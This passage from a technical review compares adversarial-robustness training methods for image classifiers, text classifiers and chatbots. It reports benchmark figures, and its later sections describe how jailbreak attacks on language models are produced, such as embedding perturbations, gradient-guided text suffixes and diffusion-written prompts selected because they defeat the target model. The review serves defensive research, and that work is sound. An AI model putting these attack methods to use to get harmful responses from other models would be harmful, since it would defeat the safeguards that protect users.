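On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4% under TextFooler and from 30.4% to 47.2% under TextBugger, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. It was the most robust of the 11 methods compared on SST-2, and nearly always the most robust on the five other classification datasets. Training took about 1.2 times as long as usual. Adding up to four adversarial versions of every SST-2 sentence to the training data gave less robustness than PURE did. The comparison leaves out high-temperature training, which had scored higher than PURE on the same test in the earlier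 benchmark, though probably with inflated confidence.

The method's parts contribute in a way that the explanation about dominant directions doesn't predict. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Version | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Removing the main direction only | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Attention step only | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Both, with an exact calculation of the direction | 24.5 | 3.9 |
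| Both, with the randomized calculation | 30.4 | 17.2 |

The attention step alone helps more than removing the main direction alone. Using an exact calculation for the removal instead of an approximate one worked less well on SST-2 and lost almost the whole gain on MRPC, where clean accuracy also fell to 75.8%. If removing that direction were the main source of robustness, the exact calculation should have worked at least as well.

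Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness regularizes training and also makes the model's behaviour harder for an attacker to predict. The regularization could make the model more robust, but the unpredictability may only disrupt the attack, as AdvFooler does. Averaging repeated queries would help separate the two effects, and fixing the random vectors during the attack would be even simpler. Without such a test, the exact version's 24.5% on SST-2 is a safer guide to PURE's robustness there than the headline 30.4%.

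PURE also works less well on Qwen2.5, a language model that predicts text from left to right. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, in percent.

| Directions removed from Qwen2.5 | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 91.4 | 9.1 | 34.3 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 91.2 | 13.2 | 39.8 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 13.7 | 39.3 | 23.6 |

Removing one direction, the standard setting, helped only against TextFooler, by 3 points. Removing three helped against all three attacks, while removing five lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points for little further benefit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found a single dimension dominated the similarities between sentences in models like BERT, while the top three dimensions contributed more equally in GPT-2, an early generative model. If Qwen2.5 resembles GPT-2 in this respect,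 removing one direction leaves most of the weakness in place.

They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters and don't know whether the gains extend to larger ones. The tests of DSRM described here used only two smaller models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, each with fewer than 130 million parameters.

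## Clean-data estimates tested on images

Two other approaches use clean data without reweighting it. One measures how steeply the loss rises as an image changes, and it comes within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet if the network has smooth activation functions. The other trains a model whose loss stays low when its parameters change, which helps mainly against attacks much smaller than the usual ones. These methods are easier to test on images than on text because the budget $\varepsilon$ in training can equal the attacker's limit.

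### The first-order estimate

Close to a clean image $x$, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change $\delta$:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

An attacker wants the allowed $\delta$ that makes $g\cdot\delta$ largest. If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every one by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. If $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the best direction is along $g$, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $g$. In general, the largest value of $g\cdot\delta$ over all changes of size 1 is the dual norm of $g$, written $\|g\|_*$. The estimate is therefore

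$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_* .$$

For example, for a three-pixel image with a gradient of $(0.3,-0.1,0.2)$ and a budget of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.06 under the pixel limit and 0.037 under the Euclidean one. Averaging over the data gives an estimate of the adversarial loss from one forward and one backward pass per image.

Unlike a sample weight, the gradient contains information about points near the sample, including images that nobody has collected. The two classifiers that no reweighting could distinguish have first-order estimates of 0.246 and 1.32, while their true adversarial losses are 0.313 and 8.000. The estimate ranks them correctly but is far too low for the fragile one.

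For a linear classifier, applying the same argument to the margin gives an exact answer. If the score is $w\cdot x+b$ and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the margin is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$. A change $\delta$ alters it by exactly $y\,w\cdot\delta$, and the most damaging allowed change lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The logistic loss always rises as the margin falls, so the adversarial loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*)}\big),$$

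with no search and no approximation. The direct estimate of the loss was too low in the example above only because the logistic loss curves upwards as the margin shrinks.

### Curvature inside the budget

A neural network's margin isn't linear in the input, so a straight-line forecast can miss badly. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, add a correction for this. They take $\ell$ to be the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the right class, so an image is misclassified when $\ell$ is above zero. Then

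$$\ell(x+\delta)\le\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon),$$

where $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the most by which the straight-line forecast can fall short, over all images and all changes up to size $\varepsilon$. For a linear score it is zero.

A small gradient does not protect a model if $\omega$ is large. Suppose the margin is $1-40\max(0,\,x-0.05)$ and the clean input is $x=0$, where the margin is 1 and its slope is zero. The first-order estimate of the harm from any attack is then zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reach $x=0.1$, where the margin is $-1$ and the model's answer is wrong. The logistic loss rises from 0.313 to 1.313.

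Tiny gradients can stall PGD on real networks too, without protecting the images from other attacks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) examined an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Ten-step PGD failed on only 0.25% of them. On those images the dual norm of the gradient averaged 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes some needing no gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

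Training can also create this kind of curvature. Training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each image in one step to the point where the first-order estimate of the loss is highest, then trains the model on that point. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a large network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 had 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a budget of 8/255, it had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack. So when the budget is large enough, a low loss at the predicted worst point does not guarantee a low loss at the actual worst point.

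### Penalizing the gradient

Finlay and Oberman trained networks to minimize the clean loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. The squared form comes from penalizing the attacker more and more for larger changes, instead of setting a hard limit on their size. The idea was old, but earlier versions hadn't matched multi-step adversarial training.

The penalty already contains a gradient, so updating the parameters means differentiating a gradient, which is a practical obstacle. Finlay and Oberman avoided this by comparing the loss at $x$ with the loss a tiny step away in a direction that increases it. Their training therefore uses slightly altered images, but for the per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, the step changes each value by less than a twentieth of the gap between adjacent pixel levels (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is much too small to be an attack.

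The test used four programs, including one that uses no gradients, to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and only the best attack result for each image was kept. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
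| Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points. That fits the network trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 was 13 points ahead under the larger attack, though its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. Even so, training with the penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training, and it raised accuracy at 8/255 from nearly zero to 41%.

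They also compared an estimate of robustness with attacks on a range of models, which the DSRM experiments did not do. Their inequality gives an approximate upper limit on each network's error, though estimating $\omega$ required some randomly altered images. At 2/255, the limits for the four defended networks ran from 16.0% to 26.6%, and the attacks produced errors of 16.8% to 24.9%. The limits were about the right size but put the networks in the wrong order, since the network with $\lambda=0.1$ had the second-lowest limit and the highest error under attack. At 8/255, the method gave a useless limit of 100% for two of the four networks, and its limit of 55.3% for the network with $\lambda=1$ was below the real error, which was at least 58.7%.

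On ImageNet, they penalized the Euclidean length of the gradient and measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label isn't among the model's five best guesses. With the stronger penalty, ResNet-50's top-5 error at 2/255 fell from 90.2% to 52.8%, but at 8/255 it was still 95.9%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with, because training one took too long.

### Smooth activations on ImageNet

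Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got much closer to adversarial training five years later, with an even simpler penalty. They used a Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and minimized

$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|g\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=4/255.$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the dual norm for the pixel limit, and $\sigma$ corrects for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from its two weights, the objective is the first-order estimate. It weights the gradient term 1.5 times as heavily as the clean loss, so it corresponds to a budget of 6/255.

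Both robust models in the table started from the same kind of pretrained network and were trained for 100 passes over the data. The middle columns show percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

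The penalized model never trained on an altered image, yet it reached 92% of the adversarially trained model's accuracy at 4/255 with 63% of the computation. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5. The gap was larger at bigger budgets, as one would expect of an estimate that ignores curvature, but it stayed below 10 points all the way to 32/255. (At 1/255 and 2/255 the comparison may flatter the penalty, since the adversarial training was aimed at 4/255.)

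Most of the improvement over earlier attempts comes from the activation function, the nonlinear step that a network applies after each layer's multiplications. Many older networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Its slope is constant within a piece and jumps at a crease, so gradient descent on the slope gets very little information. GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU, and Swin Transformers use GELU.

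To test this separately from the other features of transformers, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs, tuned it briefly to recover from the change, and then trained each version in both ways. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
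| GELU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 / 30.6 | 60.6 / 33.4 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robustness under the gradient penalty but only 1 point under adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed under the penalty, so it couldn't train properly on that objective at all. With GELU, the penalized ResNet reached 92% of the robustness of the same network trained adversarially, the same share as the transformer. This suggests that the smooth activation makes the penalty work, while the transformer mostly raises the robustness that either method can reach. Training crashed without an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a very small initial learning rate.

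Smoother activations aren't always better, at least for adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested a family of activations with an adjustable maximum second derivative, which measures the curve's sharpest bend. This maximum is 0.5 for SiLU and grows without limit as the curve approaches ReLU. Across two networks, two CIFAR datasets and three kinds of adversarial training, robustness peaked when the maximum was between 4 and 10. They trained each setting only once, and a gradient penalty might have a different optimum, but SiLU and GELU can probably be improved on.

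Used as an estimate rather than a training target, the gradient clearly separates robust from fragile models among published ImageNet models. Its average dual norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. It also ranked three adversarially trained models correctly, although clean accuracy would have ranked them the same way. But it failed on the most important comparison here, between the adversarially trained transformer and the gradient-penalized one. The adversarially trained model was more robust despite having slightly larger average gradients. Its large gradients were concentrated on images it already misclassified, where an attack could not lower accuracy further. Average gradient size is therefore not a reliable way to rank models once training has directly reduced it.

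The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the transformer to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalizing the size of the gradients, it reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The first-order formula has no term that would predict this result.

### Perturbing the parameters

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) leaves both the images and their weights in the loss alone, and perturbs the model. It minimizes

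$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v,x,y),$$

the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters. In practice, a program computes the gradient for a batch, moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original parameters. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. To first order, SAM minimizes $L+\rho\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2$, which is the same kind of estimate as before with parameters in place of pixels.

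SAM's inventors wanted better accuracy on ordinary data. It can affect robustness because a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W_1$. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, work out the consequence. Let $f$ be the model's output and $h$ its gradient with respect to the product $W_1x$. The gradient with respect to the matrix is $hx^\top$, whose length is $\|h\|\|x\|$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top h$, whose length is at most $\|W_1\|\|h\|$. Therefore

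$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|_2 .$$

If the output hardly changes when the first-layer weights $W_1$ change, it can't change quickly with the input either, as long as $W_1$ isn't too large. The parameter gradient therefore contains some information about nearby inputs, unlike a sample weight. Ma and Ying found that the parameter and input gradients were strongly correlated in trained image networks. But the inequality bounds the Euclidean length of the input gradient, and when the perturbation is limited per pixel, the relevant dual norm can be up to 55 times as large for a CIFAR image.

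*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) tested SAM against ten-step PGD. These are its CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent.

| Training | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

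SAM gained 16 points of robust accuracy at 1/255 with no loss of clean accuracy, but only 7 points at 2/255. The study didn't test SAM at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Its true robust accuracy at that budget can't be above 15.6%, since a larger budget can only help the attacker.

Wei and colleagues concede that a large gap remains and recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute when clean accuracy matters more. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken the case for this. Adversarial training at 1/255 had one point lower clean accuracy than SAM but was 60 points more robust at 2/255. SAM's advantage there is mainly speed, since ten-step adversarial training takes about five times as much computation. The trade-off is more substantial on CIFAR-100, where the same comparison showed a 5.6-point drop in clean accuracy.

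In a larger study, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, an overlapping team (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested models with AutoAttack. The Euclidean budget was 32/255, a quarter of the largest budget in the paper's own adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, SAM reached 25.4% accuracy under attack. The paper first compares this with 3.4% for training with Adam, a gain of 22 points, but the gain over plain stochastic gradient descent, which reached 11.4%, is 14 points. Adversarial training with half the test budget reached 57.9%. SAM's gains depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, a wider network improved only from 39.6% to 42.0%, and a vision transformer from 21.3% to 24.2%.

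### Why SAM helps, and where it stops

Both SAM studies attribute the gain to "robust features". In their simplified model, one feature predicts the label well and an attacker can't flip it, while $n$ weaker features each lean towards the correct label by a small amount $\eta$ and are easy to flip. Adversarial training against attacks of size $\varepsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$. SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the parameter change. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, adversarial training doubles the weight and SAM raises it by 0.7%. The two uses of $\varepsilon$ are on different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the predicted effect of SAM is small.

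The increase should be even smaller, because the proof in the 2023 paper drops a factor of $2n$ from an exponent. Restoring that factor reduces the increase to $\varepsilon^2/(3n)$. The effect still has the right sign, but it is hard to see how it could account for gains of 15 or 20 points.

A later experiment also counts against the explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile but genuine patterns in the data from attacks that exploit flaws of the particular network. SAM protected CIFAR-10 models mainly against attacks on the network's flaws. The change needed to trigger the fragile patterns was about the same size as in ordinary models, and differed from the size needed in adversarially trained models.

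Flatness itself can also be misleading. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, which made the network overconfident in the same way as the text classifiers that misled TextFooler. The loss became flatter around clean images and stayed nearly constant along an attack's path, then rose sharply. The flat regions were too small to stop the attack from changing the label. Along the path of a stronger attack, sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero beyond it, where the network was confidently wrong.

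They also derived a formula for how far an input can move before its loss rises by a given amount, using flatness alone. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the loss rises over 210 times as much as the formula allows. The derivation drops the first-order term, assuming that the gradient is zero at a minimum. But only the average gradient over the training set has to be zero there, and individual samples can have large gradients that cancel out.

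Opazo's corrected bound includes both the gradient and a curvature term. On five CIFAR-10 networks, it was typically 4% above the real rise in loss when the last layer's inputs moved by 0.001% of their length, and 38 times too high when they moved by 1%. Allowing for curvature makes the bound safe, but it quickly becomes too loose to serve as an estimate as the movement grows.

One advantage of SAM over gradient penalties for text is that it doesn't need inputs that vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues tried it on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film-review sentences and two word-swapping attacks, PSO and IGA, that search over combinations of substitutes. SAM cut PSO's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and IGA's from 84.1% to 74.5%, with clean accuracy unchanged. Accuracy under attack rose from about 65% to 70% for PSO and from about 13% to 22% for IGA. Training on sentences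 altered by TextFooler did slightly better than SAM against IGA and worse against PSO. SAM's gains are modest, and the paper doesn't report rescaling the model's confidence before the attacks, so part of the gains could come from misleading the search.

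## Methods that reweight or model the data but keep adversarial examples

Several methods add sample weights or a model of the data to adversarial training, but so far none of them has replaced it. Worst-case weights usually make an adversarially trained model slightly more robust. A model of the data can help much more, but mainly when combined with a search for harmful perturbations. When one team kept the modelled data and dropped the perturbations, attackers succeeded on 88% of harmful requests, compared with 36% for the full method.

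### Weighting adversarial losses

DSRM computes its weights from clean samples. A method that first attacks each sample and computes weights from the resulting losses also takes into account how fragile the model is around each sample. Suppose two film reviews both have a clean loss of 0.1, and an attack raises the first to 0.2 and the second to 2.0. A rule that uses only clean losses gives the reviews equal weight. With a temperature of 1, KL weights computed from the attacked losses give the first review 14% of the weight and the second 86%.

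The weighted loss is then 1.74, while the plain average of the attacked losses is 1.10. Worst-case weights cannot lower the average, so the weighted loss is an upper limit on the adversarial loss over the training set if the attack finds the true maxima. A weighted average of clean losses can fall below the adversarial loss.

*Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) introduces BiLAW, which uses a small network to set the sample weights. The network's input is the gap between the model's confidence in the correct class and in each other class. Like DSRM's algorithm, BiLAW takes a trial step and measures the loss on held-out data, but it attacks both the training and the held-out images. It also moves the weights in the opposite direction from DSRM, favouring training samples that lower the loss on the held-out images.

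TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered images. In the main result, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding BiLAW to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.1% to 53.6% and clean accuracy from 83.1% to 87.1%. The gain in robustness is about the size of the standard error for the 1,000 attacked images, so the gain in clean accuracy is more convincing.

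A simpler variant omitted the small network and computed its weights directly from the match between training and held-out gradients. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.9%, compared with 48.0% for adversarial training with equal weights, although it looked slightly better than equal weights under PGD.

*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem. Its method is "doubly" robust because it trains against the worst perturbation of each image and then against the worst weights on the perturbed images. It uses the KL formula and lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training so that the weights start out nearly equal. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 49.3% to 57.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a better attack, rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%. DSRM's gains could also mostly disappear under a better attack.

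Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, developed a theory that covers both reweighting and moving samples. They define the cost of turning a distribution $P$ into another distribution $Q$ as

$$D^c(Q\|P)=\inf_{\eta}\big\{D(\eta\|P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\}.$$

The first term penalizes reweighting the samples to get an intermediate distribution $\eta$, for example with an f-divergence. The second penalizes moving the reweighted samples to their new positions. If the movement penalty is prohibitively large, only reweighting remains, which is the case DSRM computes. If the movement penalty is small enough compared with the reweighting penalty, the neighbourhood is close to a Wasserstein one.

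Their experiments left the rule for moving images unchanged, which isolates the effect of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 51.8% for TRADES, but only from 48.4% to 48.6% for UDR, a method that penalizes movement instead of strictly limiting it. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.2 points for TRADES and 1.9 for UDR. The weights add at most two numbers to the optimization, so they take almost no extra computation, but all the images still have to go through the attack.

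### WARDEN

Adversarial training has a different purpose for chatbots, which should refuse a harmful request however the user phrases it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to stay close to any particular sentence. *Harmful* describes the response, and the prompt can be anything that triggers it.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced two methods, CAT and CAPO, that perturb the embeddings of a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply, then train the model to prefer a safe response. CAT also trains on harmless conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. CAPO instead uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original version.

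WARDEN adds KL weights to these methods. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average of the adversarial losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$ in a batch with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\tau\ln\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\},\qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa.$$

Here $r$ is the KL radius and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The logarithmic term ranges from the average loss, when $\tau$ is large, to the highest loss, when $\tau$ is small. One version of WARDEN solves for the best $\lambda$ at every step, which is quick because $\lambda$ is a single number. Another version makes $\lambda$ a trainable parameter.

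The table shows percentages before and after adding the weights, for the version that solves for $\lambda$. Attack success is an average over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, and two kinds of automated attack. The last column shows performance on 40 simple, harmless queries.

| Model and base method | Attack success | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95.0 |
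| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 → 6.3 | 90.0 → 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

CAPO cut attack success on Mistral by more than half while keeping the model useful, which is impressive. Its Zephyr result is unimpressive because a model can always resist attacks by refusing more requests of every kind.

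The small gains from adding weights to CAT are hard to distinguish from chance. The robustness tests used only 40 harmful requests. On Llama-3, the publicly released CAT model had an attack success rate of 1.3%, while the team's retrained copy had 6.3%. That difference is larger than any of the gains from adding weights to CAT in the table.

An ablation on Mistral with CAPO raises a similar doubt. Fixing $\lambda$ at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, higher than the 20.6% from solving for $\lambda$ and the 44.1% from equal weights. It should have fallen between the two, because fixing $\lambda$ at 5 should make the weights more even than solving for it does. Either results vary a lot between training runs, or badly chosen weights are worse than equal ones.

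Zhang and colleagues say WARDEN takes about as much computation as the base methods, but they don't give running times. Their claim is plausible, since calculating the weights adds only a little arithmetic after the attack. They also acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

### Coverage and search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models can resist elaborate attacks and still comply when someone rephrases or translates a request. They attribute this to poor coverage of the data distribution rather than a poor search for attacks near each training prompt.

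Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over all prompts that lead to harmful responses, and $R_{\text{emp}}$ the same average over the training prompts. Let $\hat R$ be the average loss that the search actually finds. The total error splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{search}}.$$

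More PGD steps can reduce the search error, but if an entire way of phrasing requests is missing from the training set, neither extra steps nor reweighting the training prompts can add it.

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) treats the two errors separately. To improve coverage, it uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and responses jointly instead of only predicting a response from a prompt. The model can therefore take a harmful response and sample many different prompts that might precede it. To improve the search, DAT applies CAT's embedding perturbations to the sampled prompts.

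### The bound and its fidelity assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that if $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's prompts, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value the worst-case loss can take. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, averaged over harmful responses, between the true distribution of prompts for a harmful response and the diffusion model's distribution. It is not a perturbation budget in this formula.

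For any one response, the probability that the two distributions share contributes equally to both averages and cancels. The remaining probability is at most the total variation distance, and moving it from one prompt to another changes the loss by at most $2M$ per unit of probability. Averaging over responses gives the bound. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two losses differ by at most 1.

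The fidelity assumption, that $\varepsilon$ is small, is strong because the diffusion model has to give nearly the right probability to each exact prompt. If 30% of real prompts are in languages the model never generates, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3. As with DSRM's equal distances, generating a near-copy of a missing prompt does not reduce $\varepsilon$. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because the true distribution of prompts is unknown.

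The training procedure also departs from the theorem. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from the diffusion model for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tested them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept the most effective 16 (1.6%) for each behaviour. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, this selection would give a total variation distance of about 0.98 from the true distribution, and the bound would be almost as large as its maximum of $2M$, which is useless. The loss also has no natural upper limit. They note that clipping would impose one, but they removed the loss thresholds from CAT because this improved robustness.

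The theorem doesn't explain why DAT works. The filter seems to matter a lot. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, instead of the 16 most effective, lowered robustness to diffusion-written prompts from 78% to 39%. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. The DAT paper concludes that the training prompts must come from the part of the distribution that triggers harmful responses. But choosing prompts because they defeat the target model is also a kind of adversarial search, using sampling instead of gradients.

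### Training without the perturbations

The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B. The first six rows show attack success, so lower is better. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on embedding perturbations combined with attacks on the text itself. The "Diffusion-only" ablation trains on the selected prompts without perturbing their embeddings.

| Test | Undefended | CAT | MixAT | Diffusion-only | DAT |
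|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided text search | 39 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 30 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Random changes to the text | 99 | 0 | 2 | 88 | 0 |
| Repeated sampling of the plain request | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 98 | 88 | 77 | 23 | 32 |
| Any of these attacks | 100 | 88 | 77 | 88 | 36 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 66 | 46 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
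| General knowledge | 64 | 64 | 61 | 64 | 64 |

CAT has perturbations but no generated prompts, and Diffusion-only has the reverse. In both cases, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of the requests, compared with 36% when the two components were combined. For this model, then, neither better coverage nor the search made up for the lack of the other.

The perturbations do have a price. Diffusion-only scored 54% for helpfulness on harmless requests, while DAT scored 46%, the same as CAT.

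DAT's overall lead depends almost entirely on the diffusion-written prompts, and DAT's training used prompts from the same kind of source (for different harmful requests). Without that attack, the other rows imply that at least one attack would succeed on 8% to 18% of requests for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT, so DAT might be no better than either. In DAT's favour, diffusion-written prompts that worked on one model also tended to work on others, so they probably expose a general weakness.

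On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT. DAT scored 46% for helpfulness on harmless requests, compared with 54% for CAT and 75% for the undefended model.

The ablation is the closest available test of whether a better data distribution can replace perturbations. It had an advantage over DSRM, because a program had written new prompts and selected the ones that worked as attacks. Still, refusing harmful requests differs from classifying film reviews, where an attacker has to leave the correct label unchanged.

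### How much computation is left to save

These hybrids all still search for adversarial examples, the computation that clean-data training was meant to avoid. Holtz and colleagues identify this search as the main computational burden of BiLAW, which took 104 hours to train on one graphics card. Replacing PGD with a one-step attack throughout made training 5.8 times as fast, and accuracy under PGD fell only from 57.4% to 56.1%. DAT also requires generating and testing 100,000 prompts before training starts.

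However, the search now takes much less compute than it did when it had to produce text. R2D2, for example, continually updates a pool of text attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* counts $5(B+1)$ forward passes for a single update of one of these attacks, where $B$ is the number of candidates evaluated at each attack step. With 100 candidates, that is 505 passes.

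In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared R2D2 with methods that perturb vectors. They adapted language models to classify IMDB film reviews, a task on which Gao and colleagues also tested DSRM. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings. The table gives the computation per training step, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

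| Model | R2D2 (text) | CAT (embeddings) | LAT (internal vectors) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 | 185 | 167 | 140 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331 | 76 | 66 | 39 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 | 32 | 29 | 20 |

R2D2 takes 5 to 22 times as much computation as LAT. LAT also produced more robust models in this comparison, although R2D2 might have improved with longer training. On Llama, a gradient-guided attack that appends text to the review succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 58% against the model trained with R2D2 and 2% against the one trained with LAT.

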